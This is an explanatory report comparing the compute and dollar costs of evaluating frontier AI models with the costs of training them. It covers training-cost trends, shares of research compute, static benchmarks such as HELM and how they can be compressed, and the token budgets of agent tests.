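# Whether evaluating frontier AI models costs far less than training them

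## What it costs to build a frontier model, and what counts as evaluating one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Only a few companies build such models, and the computing for each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how it works internally. Developers evaluate their own models. Overseers, which are government bodies, international agencies and independent organisations, evaluate models they did not build.

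People who design rules for frontier AI have usually assumed that evaluating a model costs a tiny fraction of building it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a regime in which training runs above 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used to measure computation) receive extra scrutiny. Government institutes would test these models for dangerous dual-use abilities, effects on society, security flaws and the risk of losing control of them. Belfield expects compliance to cost little relative to development, because only very rich organisations can afford to train above the threshold. This expectation covers the developer's costs but not the government's, which would also be relatively low only if the tests themselves are cheap.

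How much a public body can test depends on how the cost of evaluation compares with the cost of training. If a thorough evaluation costs a hundredth as much as training the model, a modest public body can check every important release and still have money left for its own research. If it costs a tenth or a half as much, the body needs a budget approaching a developer's, or it must test less or accept the developer's own results unchecked. Small states face the same choice. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, consider frontier training out of reach for nearly all of them but list independent testing among the things they can afford, at tens of millions of dollars a year.

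### How developers build a model, and how anyone tests it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but is a poor assistant.

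Post-training turns the network into something people can use. The developer first trains it on a much smaller set of good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning has an unusual cost structure because the model must write out all its attempts token by token, just as it later does for paying customers, before it can learn from them.

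The final training run is the pre-training and post-training of the model that a company eventually releases to the public. Companies also use a great deal of compute to run small-scale experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release. "Research compute" refers to all of this computing, including final training runs.

Evaluations vary just as much. In a question-and-answer test, the model answers a fixed set of questions, and a program, a person or another model marks the answers. An agent test gives the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a task with many steps that may take hours. Some agent tests ask the model to do AI research, which requires computing power to train other models as well as to run the model being tested. Evaluators often repeat a test many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. They also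 try to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, better tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning, which is called elicitation. Interpretability research examines the computations inside the model as well as what it writes. Nearly all of this work needs staff, sometimes including specialists in biology or computer security, and a safe place to run the tests.

Apart from staff and premises, these activities use time on AI chips, just as training does. The same conversion from computation to money therefore works for both.

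### From FLOP to dollars

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost. Outsiders can often estimate how many FLOP it took, from the size of the model and the quantity of data, and then put a price on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, does this with a short formula, given by Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

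cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of FLOP a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chip achieves in practice, which is always well below 100% because chips wait for data, for memory and for each other. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the expression in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total work by that figure gives the number of chip-hours, which have a market price.

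A final training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would cost about $800 million on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour. That run is five times Belfield's threshold and 25 times the 2×10^25 FLOP that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An H800 has a top speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation it completes about 1.25×10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run would therefore need about 400 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

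The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. For pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, Denain and Wu allow utilisation to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the example above is at the favourable end of the utilisation range. The same run costs $2.8 billion at 15% and $3, and $600 million at 35% and $1.50. For a model trained in a coarser 8-bit format, they assume a chip speed of 1.513×10^15, which would reduce the $800 million to about $525 million.

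The conversion from FLOP to dollars is least certain for reinforcement learning. Generating text keeps chips much less busy than pre-training does, and Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5–20% in their main text and at 1–10% in their appendix. A FLOP at 10% utilisation costs three and a half times as much as a FLOP at 35%. A model being evaluated also generates text, so its FLOP will tend to be expensive too, and a comparison in FLOP will usually understate the cost of evaluation relative to training.

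### How training costs have grown

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed historical study. It covers 45 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and prices their final training runs in two ways. The first method takes the estimated purchase cost of the chips, servers and networking, depreciates it as better hardware appears, charges each run for the share of the hardware's life it used, and adds the cost of electricity. The second, cruder method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company.

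The cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 on by the first method (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), and by a factor of 2.6 a year by the second. The second method, which uses rental prices, gave costs about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues prefer the first because large developers own their chips or have private deals. It gives $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These individual estimates are imprecise, and for models trained on Nvidia-type chips the researchers trust them only to within a factor of three or four.

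The hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million charged to the training run. The run was charged for only part of the hardware's price because the same machines went on to do other work. An overseer can avoid paying the purchase price up front by renting chips, unless it has to own them for security or guaranteed access.

For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments, failed attempts and the developer's own evaluations. Research staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total, chips and other hardware 47–65%, and energy only 2–6%. The highest staff share, for Gemini Ultra, may be too high, because the paper on that model lists 941 contributors and the researchers had to guess how much time each one gave. Without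 equity, the staff share falls to roughly a fifth to a third. These few cases show no sign that staff become a minor cost as models grow. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, development hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the number of listed contributors also rose, from 25 to 284, so the staff share changed little. The researchers warn against projecting that share forward, and all four models are now old. Still, an estimate of development costs that counts only chips omits a large part of the total, as does an estimate of testing costs that counts only tokens.

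### What a frontier run costs in 2026

There is less evidence for current costs. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projected a cost of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. Their figures support the older trend less strongly than they appear to, because they rely partly on a consultancy's estimate and partly on Cottier and colleagues.

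At 2.4 times a year, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to about $550 million after three years, in 2026. At a faster rate that Woodward and Rogoyski also quote from Epoch AI, 3.5 times a year since 2020, it would grow to $1.7 billion. The worked example of $800 million lies between these rough figures. Half a billion to a billion dollars seems a reasonable estimate for the final run of a leading model in 2026, though it could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

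Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability is getting cheaper to reach. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, and they estimate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. The cost of a test depends on how hard the test is and how long the model works at it, so there is no reason for it to fall in step with the cost of training. A test that costs very little compared with training a frontier model can therefore be a serious expense compared with training a cheaper model that matches last year's frontier.

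### The final run is the smaller part of research compute

The comparison so far has been with the cost of a single training run, but developers spend far more than that on computing. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with their spending on the final training runs of the models they released.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
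| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, including that of GPT-4.5, and the other $4.5 billion on scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, come from the documents they had to publish for their listings.

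There was no such disclosure for the final runs, so Denain and Wu applied the formula above to FLOP estimates from Epoch's database of models. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between paying for the computing and publishing the result. To gauge the uncertainty, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values for utilisation, price and, where a company had not disclosed enough, FLOP. Each calculation used the same utilisation and price for all models, because they took these to reflect market conditions at the time. This is cautious, because errors in these values then shift the results for all models in the same direction and cannot cancel out.

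The error bars are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run total, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, and even that is a lower bound because the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's true share is probably below the estimated 12.3%, because its research compute counts fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns. Final runs would also make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often through queues, crashes and debugging.

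Despite the caveats, the final run used the smaller part of the compute at all three companies, even though their research compute differed by a factor of more than twenty. The final run's share might be expected to be higher at followers than at leaders, since followers can learn from others which ideas work and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle it.

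The result seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. The newer shares imply multiples of about 4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. The multiples differ partly because the older one covers work towards one particular model, while the newer ones cover everything a company's researchers did in a year. The older multiple is also based largely on evidence from GPT-3 and other models of its time. For a company like OpenAI, 10 is the better multiple to use, though it describes a single year.

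### What developers spend in all

Denain and Wu hoped that more stock-market listings would produce better data, and Anthropic's has partly done so. The company published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and an amended version on November 2. Computing is its largest operating expense, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $18.8 billion for the first nine months. This single expense line covers more than the cost of serving customers, and neither source gives a separate figure for training or research.

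Total spending is easier to work out. Revenue over the nine months was $33.2 billion and the operating loss was $1.3 billion, so operating costs were about $34.5 billion. A little over half of that went to compute and infrastructure. The total also includes spending unrelated to AI development, such as about $2 billion in matched charitable donations in the third quarter.

The best available split between research and other spending is Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which is based on press reports of Anthropic's finances. Epoch estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs, for a total of $9.7 billion. Epoch calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but they are fairly consistent with the filing. Sacra reports 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, against the $4.5 billion Epoch assumed,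 and compute and infrastructure spending of $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year. If Epoch's $6.8 billion for the year's compute is right, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of it in the last quarter. That would be a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third quarter, a figure derived from the growth rate in 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

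The 2025 split cannot be applied to 2026. In Epoch's breakdown, serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the entire compute line. Serving must therefore have become much cheaper per dollar of revenue, but nobody outside the company can see by how much, and research compute is whatever remains. If research took between a third and three-fifths of the line, it came to between $6 billion and $11 billion in nine months. That range is only a supposition, though even its lower end exceeds the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

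Research compute was around half of total spending at all three companies that Epoch AI covers: 42% at Anthropic in 2025, 45% at MiniMax over the first three quarters of that year, and 59% at Z.ai over the first half.

### Three yardsticks

A statement such as "testing costs one per cent" means little unless readers know what the one per cent is of. The figures above give three possible totals. Suppose an overseer spends $5 million, an invented figure, on computing for a set of tests.

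| Yardstick | What it counts | Example | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Pre-training and post-training of released models | $500 million (OpenAI, 2024) | 1% |
| Research compute | All computing for research and development, final runs included | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | 0.1% |
| Total spending | Research compute, serving customers, staff and everything else | $9.7 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.05% |

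The same tests look ten times cheaper in the second row than in the first because OpenAI's research compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. At MiniMax, where final runs took a larger share, comparing the tests with research compute instead of final runs would make them look only about four times cheaper. The size of the developer matters even more. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai's final runs cost roughly $27 million, so $5 million of tests would equal nearly a fifth of that.

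Each measure suits a different purpose. The final training run is the natural comparison for working out how much a testing requirement adds to the price of a model. Legal thresholds also count the FLOP of a training run, and outsiders have more estimates for the final run than for the other measures. Research compute is better for judging whether an overseer can keep up with a developer, because the developer uses it to run the experiments that help it understand its own models. Total spending is best for judging how much a company could afford to pay, for instance through a fee that funds outside testing.

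Any of these ratios can mislead if its two sides cover different periods or different amounts of the work. The final-run figure for OpenAI covers a year's releases, while the price of a test normally refers to one model, so an overseer that examines five releases a year pays that price five times. The published price of a test also usually covers only running the finished version, just as the commonly quoted price of a model covers only its final training run. It leaves out building the test, trying it on weaker models, repairing it and running it again. The cost of running the finished test is the right comparison for a final training run, but a comparison with research compute should also include all the computing the overseer used to develop the test.

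## Question-and-answer tests and the arithmetic of compute

Question-and-answer tests, also called static tests or benchmarks because their questions are fixed, are the cheapest kind of evaluation. Three quantities determine their cost relative to training: the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model (N), the number of tokens in its training data (D), and the number of tokens it processes during the test (T).

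### The basic ratio

To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes more, because the algorithm must then work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. It involves two calculations for each parameter, as *CWM* (2025) explains: one for the parameter itself and one for the input it acted on. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND in all. The accounting comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and it gives a simple ratio:

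cost of test ÷ cost of pre-training = 2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D

The parameter count N cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to test and to train. This also holds for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as long as N counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

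Suppose a benchmark takes 100 million tokens and the model was trained on 15 trillion. The training figure is an assumption, since the leading American developers do not publish theirs, but it is close to the 14.8 trillion that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for an earlier DeepSeek model. The ratio is 10^8 ÷ (3 × 1.5×10^13), or about two parts in a million. If pre-training cost $500 million, the benchmark would cost about $1,100, and an evaluator would have to run it 450,000 times to match that spending.

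### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only FLOP, and a FLOP costs more when a model is writing text than in pre-training. A model reads a question all at once, which keeps the chip busy, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and fetching takes longer than the arithmetic unless the chip is answering many requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the break-even number of simultaneous requests for the simplest case, a model running on one chip:

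break-even number = bytes per parameter × chip speed ÷ (2 × memory speed)

For an H800 chip and two bytes per parameter, this comes to about 300 requests at a time. With only 30, the chip would do useful arithmetic a tenth of the time, and each token would take ten times as much chip time. The effect is small for multiple-choice tests because they consist almost entirely of input. An evaluator with thousands of questions can also reduce it by sending many of them at once.

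Caching, by contrast, lowers the cost. Many tests put the same instructions and worked examples in front of every question, and the system can process that text once and store the result. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) lists peak prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro of $1.32 per million tokens of new input and $0.044 per million tokens of cached input, a thirtieth as much.

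Long texts take more compute per token, because a model relates each token to the ones before it through a mechanism called attention, and this work grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, the term Kaplan and colleagues include for attention increases the 2N by a fraction n ÷ 12d, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With d at 7,168, the value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2,000-token question adds about 2%, while a text of 86,000 tokens would double the compute per token. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself uses a selective form of attention that takes less compute.) Ordinary exam questions are short enough that this increase can be ignored. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, leaves attention out of its training estimates because it typically took less than 10% of the compute.

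The formula also compares the test with pre-training alone. Adding post-training to the denominator lowers the ratio further. For DeepSeek-V3 this made little difference, because post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU-hours. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. If a developer now uses as much compute for it as for pre-training, the ratio of the test's compute to that of the final run is half of T ÷ 3D.

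Most outside evaluators pay per token, at a price that includes a profit margin. Erdil found that companies hosting open models charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Margins can be much higher when a developer sells its own model.

DeepSeek has published enough figures to compare these effects. In one day in early 2025, its service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* puts the day's cost at $87,072, with chips at $2 an hour, which works out to about 56,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, so serving a token took 0.31 times as many GPU-hours as training on one, close to the one third in the formula. The match is partly luck, because caching happened to make up for the inefficiency of generating text. If we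 count only the tokens that DeepSeek had to compute, the ratio rises to 0.56.

At DeepSeek's list prices, the same day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, about six and a half times the running cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* notes that this margin is theoretical. A benchmark of 100 million tokens with the same mix of input and output would cost DeepSeek $11 to run and an outside customer $72 at list price. These amounts are about 2 and 13 millionths of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reports for training V3.

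Recent frontier prices give a similar result. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark of simulated drug research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 processed 41 million tokens for $248. The tasks have several steps, but 95% of the tokens were input, as in a question-and-answer test. At the same rate, 100 million tokens would cost $600, or roughly a millionth of the cost of a $500 million final training run. Even if the formula were wrong by a factor of a hundred, a benchmark of this size would still cost only 0.02% as much as pre-training.

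### HELM, the large static benchmark of 2022

The best-documented static test is HELM, which Stanford researchers introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They tried to test all the well-known models of the time on the same questions under the same conditions, covering 30 models and 42 scenarios, from legal reasoning to summarising news. They also published what it cost to test each model.

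| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 327 million | $10,926 |
| davinci (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 175 billion | 422 million | $8,440 |
| curie (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 423 million | $846 |
| ada (OpenAI) | 350 million | 423 million | $169 |
| code-cushman-001 (OpenAI) | 12 billion | 43 million | $85 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 581 million | 4,200 GPU-hours |
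| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | 599 million | 540 GPU-hours |

The range of $85 to $10,926 exaggerates the differences a little, because the $85 model specialised in code and was run on only about a tenth of the test. OpenAI's three general models in the table all processed about 420 million tokens, and their costs differed only because OpenAI charged different prices per token, with davinci priced at fifty times as much as ada. An evaluator can therefore budget for a static test in advance, because the list of questions largely determines T and the price list gives the price per token.

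GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the formula, running HELM on it took 0.05% of its pre-training compute. The $8,440 that the Stanford team paid was about 0.2% of the $4 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for the hardware costs of developing GPT-3. The two percentages have different denominators, and the second includes OpenAI's margin, but both are far below 1%. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same 422 million test tokens would take about 0.0009% of pre-training compute. Training sets have grown about fiftyfold since GPT-3, so the share of compute needed to run a fixed list of questions has fallen by the same factor.

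Testing all the models took $38,001 in fees and about 19,500 GPU-hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total at roughly $100,000. That is on the high side, since the total would be about $87,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. But neither figure includes the cost of testing three closed models, which their developers covered.

Reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer, have made T less predictable. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for a set of seven popular benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million tokens at a total cost of $109, while o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million at a cost of $2,767. The same questions cost 25 times more with o1, partly because it produced more tokens and partly because each token cost more.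 That is a real obstacle for a small laboratory, but it is still negligible compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Why a hundred questions can replace fourteen thousand

Evaluators can make static tests even cheaper by asking fewer questions. If one model answers 80% of a benchmark correctly and another answers 50%, the first will almost certainly score higher on 100 questions picked at random, and thousands more would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Questions also overlap, since a model that solves one algebra problem usually solves others like it, so each similar problem adds little information.

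In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of HELM was redundant. They took the published scores of 37 models, drew 1,000 random samples of the benchmark's contents, and checked how often the ranking changed. Cutting the number of examples by a factor of ten produced nearly the same ranking, and even a cut by a factor of 400 sorted the models into the same small groups. Dropping whole scenarios was much more damaging, because a legal question can replace another legal question but not a summarising task. An evaluator who needs to save money should therefore use fewer examples in each scenario and keep all the scenarios.

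Flash-HELM is a version of the HELM benchmark that reduces computation by testing lower-ranked models on fewer examples. An evaluator first runs a new model on 20 examples and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly outside the top places, testing stops, because its exact rank matters little. Otherwise the evaluator moves on to 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, and finally the full set. On seven models that were not used in the analysis, Flash-HELM reduced computation by a factor of up to 200 and gave ranks very close to the full benchmark's. The saving is smallest for the strongest models, which are the ones overseers most need to test.

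A more elaborate method chooses the questions using the results of models that have already taken the whole test. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied it to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from marketing to mathematics. They recorded which earlier models had answered each question correctly, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the questions into 100 groups with similar patterns. From each group they kept the most typical question, the anchor, and gave it a weight equal to the group's share of the benchmark. If an anchor represents 2% of the questions, a correct answer to it adds two percentage points to the estimated score.

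Polo and colleagues improved on this with item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests such as the SAT. It models the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α·θ + β))

Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, α is how much the question depends on each ability, and β is the question's difficulty. The earlier models' results are used to estimate α and β for every question. A new model's answers to the 100 anchors are then enough to estimate its θ, and the equation predicts how it would do on the other 13,900. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adapts this method, using ten abilities per model. For recent models in the original study, the best version of the method came within 1.9 percentage points of the true MMLU score on average.

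The method requires running many models on the full benchmark first, and the anchors work only while new models succeed and fail in the same patterns as old ones. Polo and colleagues warn that predictions can go wrong for a model that specialises in one field. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) adds that a compressed benchmark can miss important examples and so understate a model's limitations. This is a more serious problem for an overseer than for someone ranking models. If a model gives dangerous answers to three questions in 14,000, its average barely changes, and a set of 100 anchors would probably include none of the three.

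### When testing can cost more than training

For a finished frontier model, compression saves an evaluator perhaps a thousand dollars. It matters much more when someone tests the same model repeatedly. An early example is Pythia, a family of small open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training. It has 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the team saved 154 versions (checkpoints) of each, which makes 2,464 checkpoints to test. Perlitz and colleagues write that testing checkpoints "may even surpass" pre-training in cost.

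They do not give a calculation, but published figures make the remark plausible. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took 33,500 GPU-hours to train. HELM took 860 GPU-hours on GPT-J, an open model of similar size. At that rate, running HELM on all 154 checkpoints of the Pythia model would take about 132,000 GPU-hours, about four times as many as training it took.

HELM used 611 million tokens to test GPT-J, and Pythia was trained on 300 billion, so by the formula one test should take 0.07% of the compute used for pre-training, or 23 GPU-hours, and 154 tests should take about a tenth of it. One test actually used 860 GPU-hours, nearly forty times the prediction. The two projects may have used different chips, but most of the gap probably comes from low utilisation. Testing takes more GPU-hours than training here only because the tests were frequent, the hardware was used inefficiently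 and the training set was small by current standards.

With k tests during training, the ratio becomes kT ÷ 3D. Researchers choose k, and they limit it to save compute. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models learn to handle ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints for the smallest model but only 20 for the others. Frontier models can be tested more freely. Running the 100-million-token benchmark at 154 checkpoints would take about 0.03% of the compute used for pre-training, so the compute needed for static tests is no reason to wait until training has finished.

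### What static tests no longer tell an overseer

The low price reflects how little these tests now reveal about the best models. Scores on older benchmarks have bunched near the top. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses only 11 billion parameters per token. Before any post-training, the model scored 85.8% on MMLU and 88.2% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, within half a point of the best of the six models compared. An average error of two points was harmless when models were far apart, but it is too large to separate models this close together. Even the full benchmarks may not rank such models reliably. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's top two models swapped places depending on whether a third, weaker model was included.

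A single score is also hard to interpret. A high score may mean that the questions were in the training data, and HELM acknowledges that it had limited means of detecting this. A low score may result from how the questions were presented. In HELM, Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on a common-sense test when it judged each possible answer separately, but 30.2%, hardly better than guessing, when it saw the options together.

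These tests mainly measure whether a model can correctly answer prewritten questions. An overseer of current models needs to know whether they can break into a computer network, carry out a research project or work around a restriction, and a model can know every relevant fact without being able to do any of these. To find out, evaluators have to give the model tools and let it work, so T depends on how long it works.

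## Tests of AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent works in rounds. In each round, the model reads the history so far and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The scaffold, the software around the model, carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The rounds continue until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

### Why agent runs use so many tokens

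A model remembers nothing between rounds, so the scaffold sends it the whole history every time. Suppose each round adds 1,500 tokens. After 80 rounds the history is 120,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel. But the model has processed 1,500 tokens, then 3,000, then 4,500 and so on, which adds up to 4.9 million. With a tokens added per round and R rounds:

total tokens = a × R × (R + 1) ÷ 2

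Twice as many rounds therefore take about four times as many tokens. Many scaffolds limit this growth through compaction, in which the model summarizes the history when it reaches a set length and continues from the summary. Total token use then grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use as eight models each attempted 500 software repair tasks four times. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as models answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as models discussing code with a user over several turns. Most of the increase was input. In a cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached history was the largest item in every phase, although cached tokens are the cheapest kind. A run of 5 million tokens can thus contain only a hundred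 thousand or so that the model had not processed before, and it costs much less than it would if every token were new.

The cost of an agent run is also hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of the four runs of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use before starting. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and the predictions were consistently too low. The usual solution is a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use on one attempt. This caps the cost but can also lower the score.

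### How much larger budgets raise scores

The most systematic evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than most evaluators allow. Their main experiment used five benchmarks to test six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to twelve models.

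All models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. They could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. In one version of the experiment, models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other they received only confirmation that it had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each version. The cybersecurity tests also had five runs per task, but only with feedback.

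| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Budget per run (tokens) | Usual published budget | Average gain above the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million | 0.9–7.3 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million | 0.5–16 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 points |
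| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 points |
| Cyber challenges | Short hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million | not compared | not compared |
| The Last Ones | Attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million | not compared | not compared |

Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The two large gains differed greatly between models. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so solving one more raises a score by about eight points. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the cyber challenges, and three of the five models were still improving at the limit on The Last Ones.

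Scores on HealthBench barely changed although the token budget rose more than six-hundredfold. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, or try an exploit to see whether it gains access, but it has no comparable way to test medical advice.

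Feedback mattered for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were right and by 8.3 points when it did not. Which figure an overseer should use depends on the danger being assessed. A cyber test with feedback is realistic because someone breaking into a network usually finds out at once whether an attempt has succeeded, but someone asking for a novel scientific analysis may have no way of checking it. Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

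The study's small gains on the two software benchmarks seem to conflict with AISI's own summary of its research. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The difference lies in the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain above the largest budgets already in use, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. For SWE-Bench Pro, the whole range from 1 million to 10 million lies below that point. Both results fit a curve that climbs steeply at first and flattens somewhere around 10 million tokens. An evaluator who already allows a generous budget on these tests would gain almost nothing by raising it, while one who stops at a million tokens misses a good deal. (AISI does not specify whether the 25% is in percentage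 points or relative to the lower score, so an exact comparison is impossible.)

Another apparent conflict is with Bai and colleagues, who found that an agent's success on a problem rose slightly from its cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. But those agents mostly decided for themselves when to stop, and in the expensive runs they often got stuck opening and editing the same files again and again, which more tokens could not fix. More tokens do help an agent that is still making progress when its budget runs out, as in the runs that succeeded only with AISI's larger budgets.

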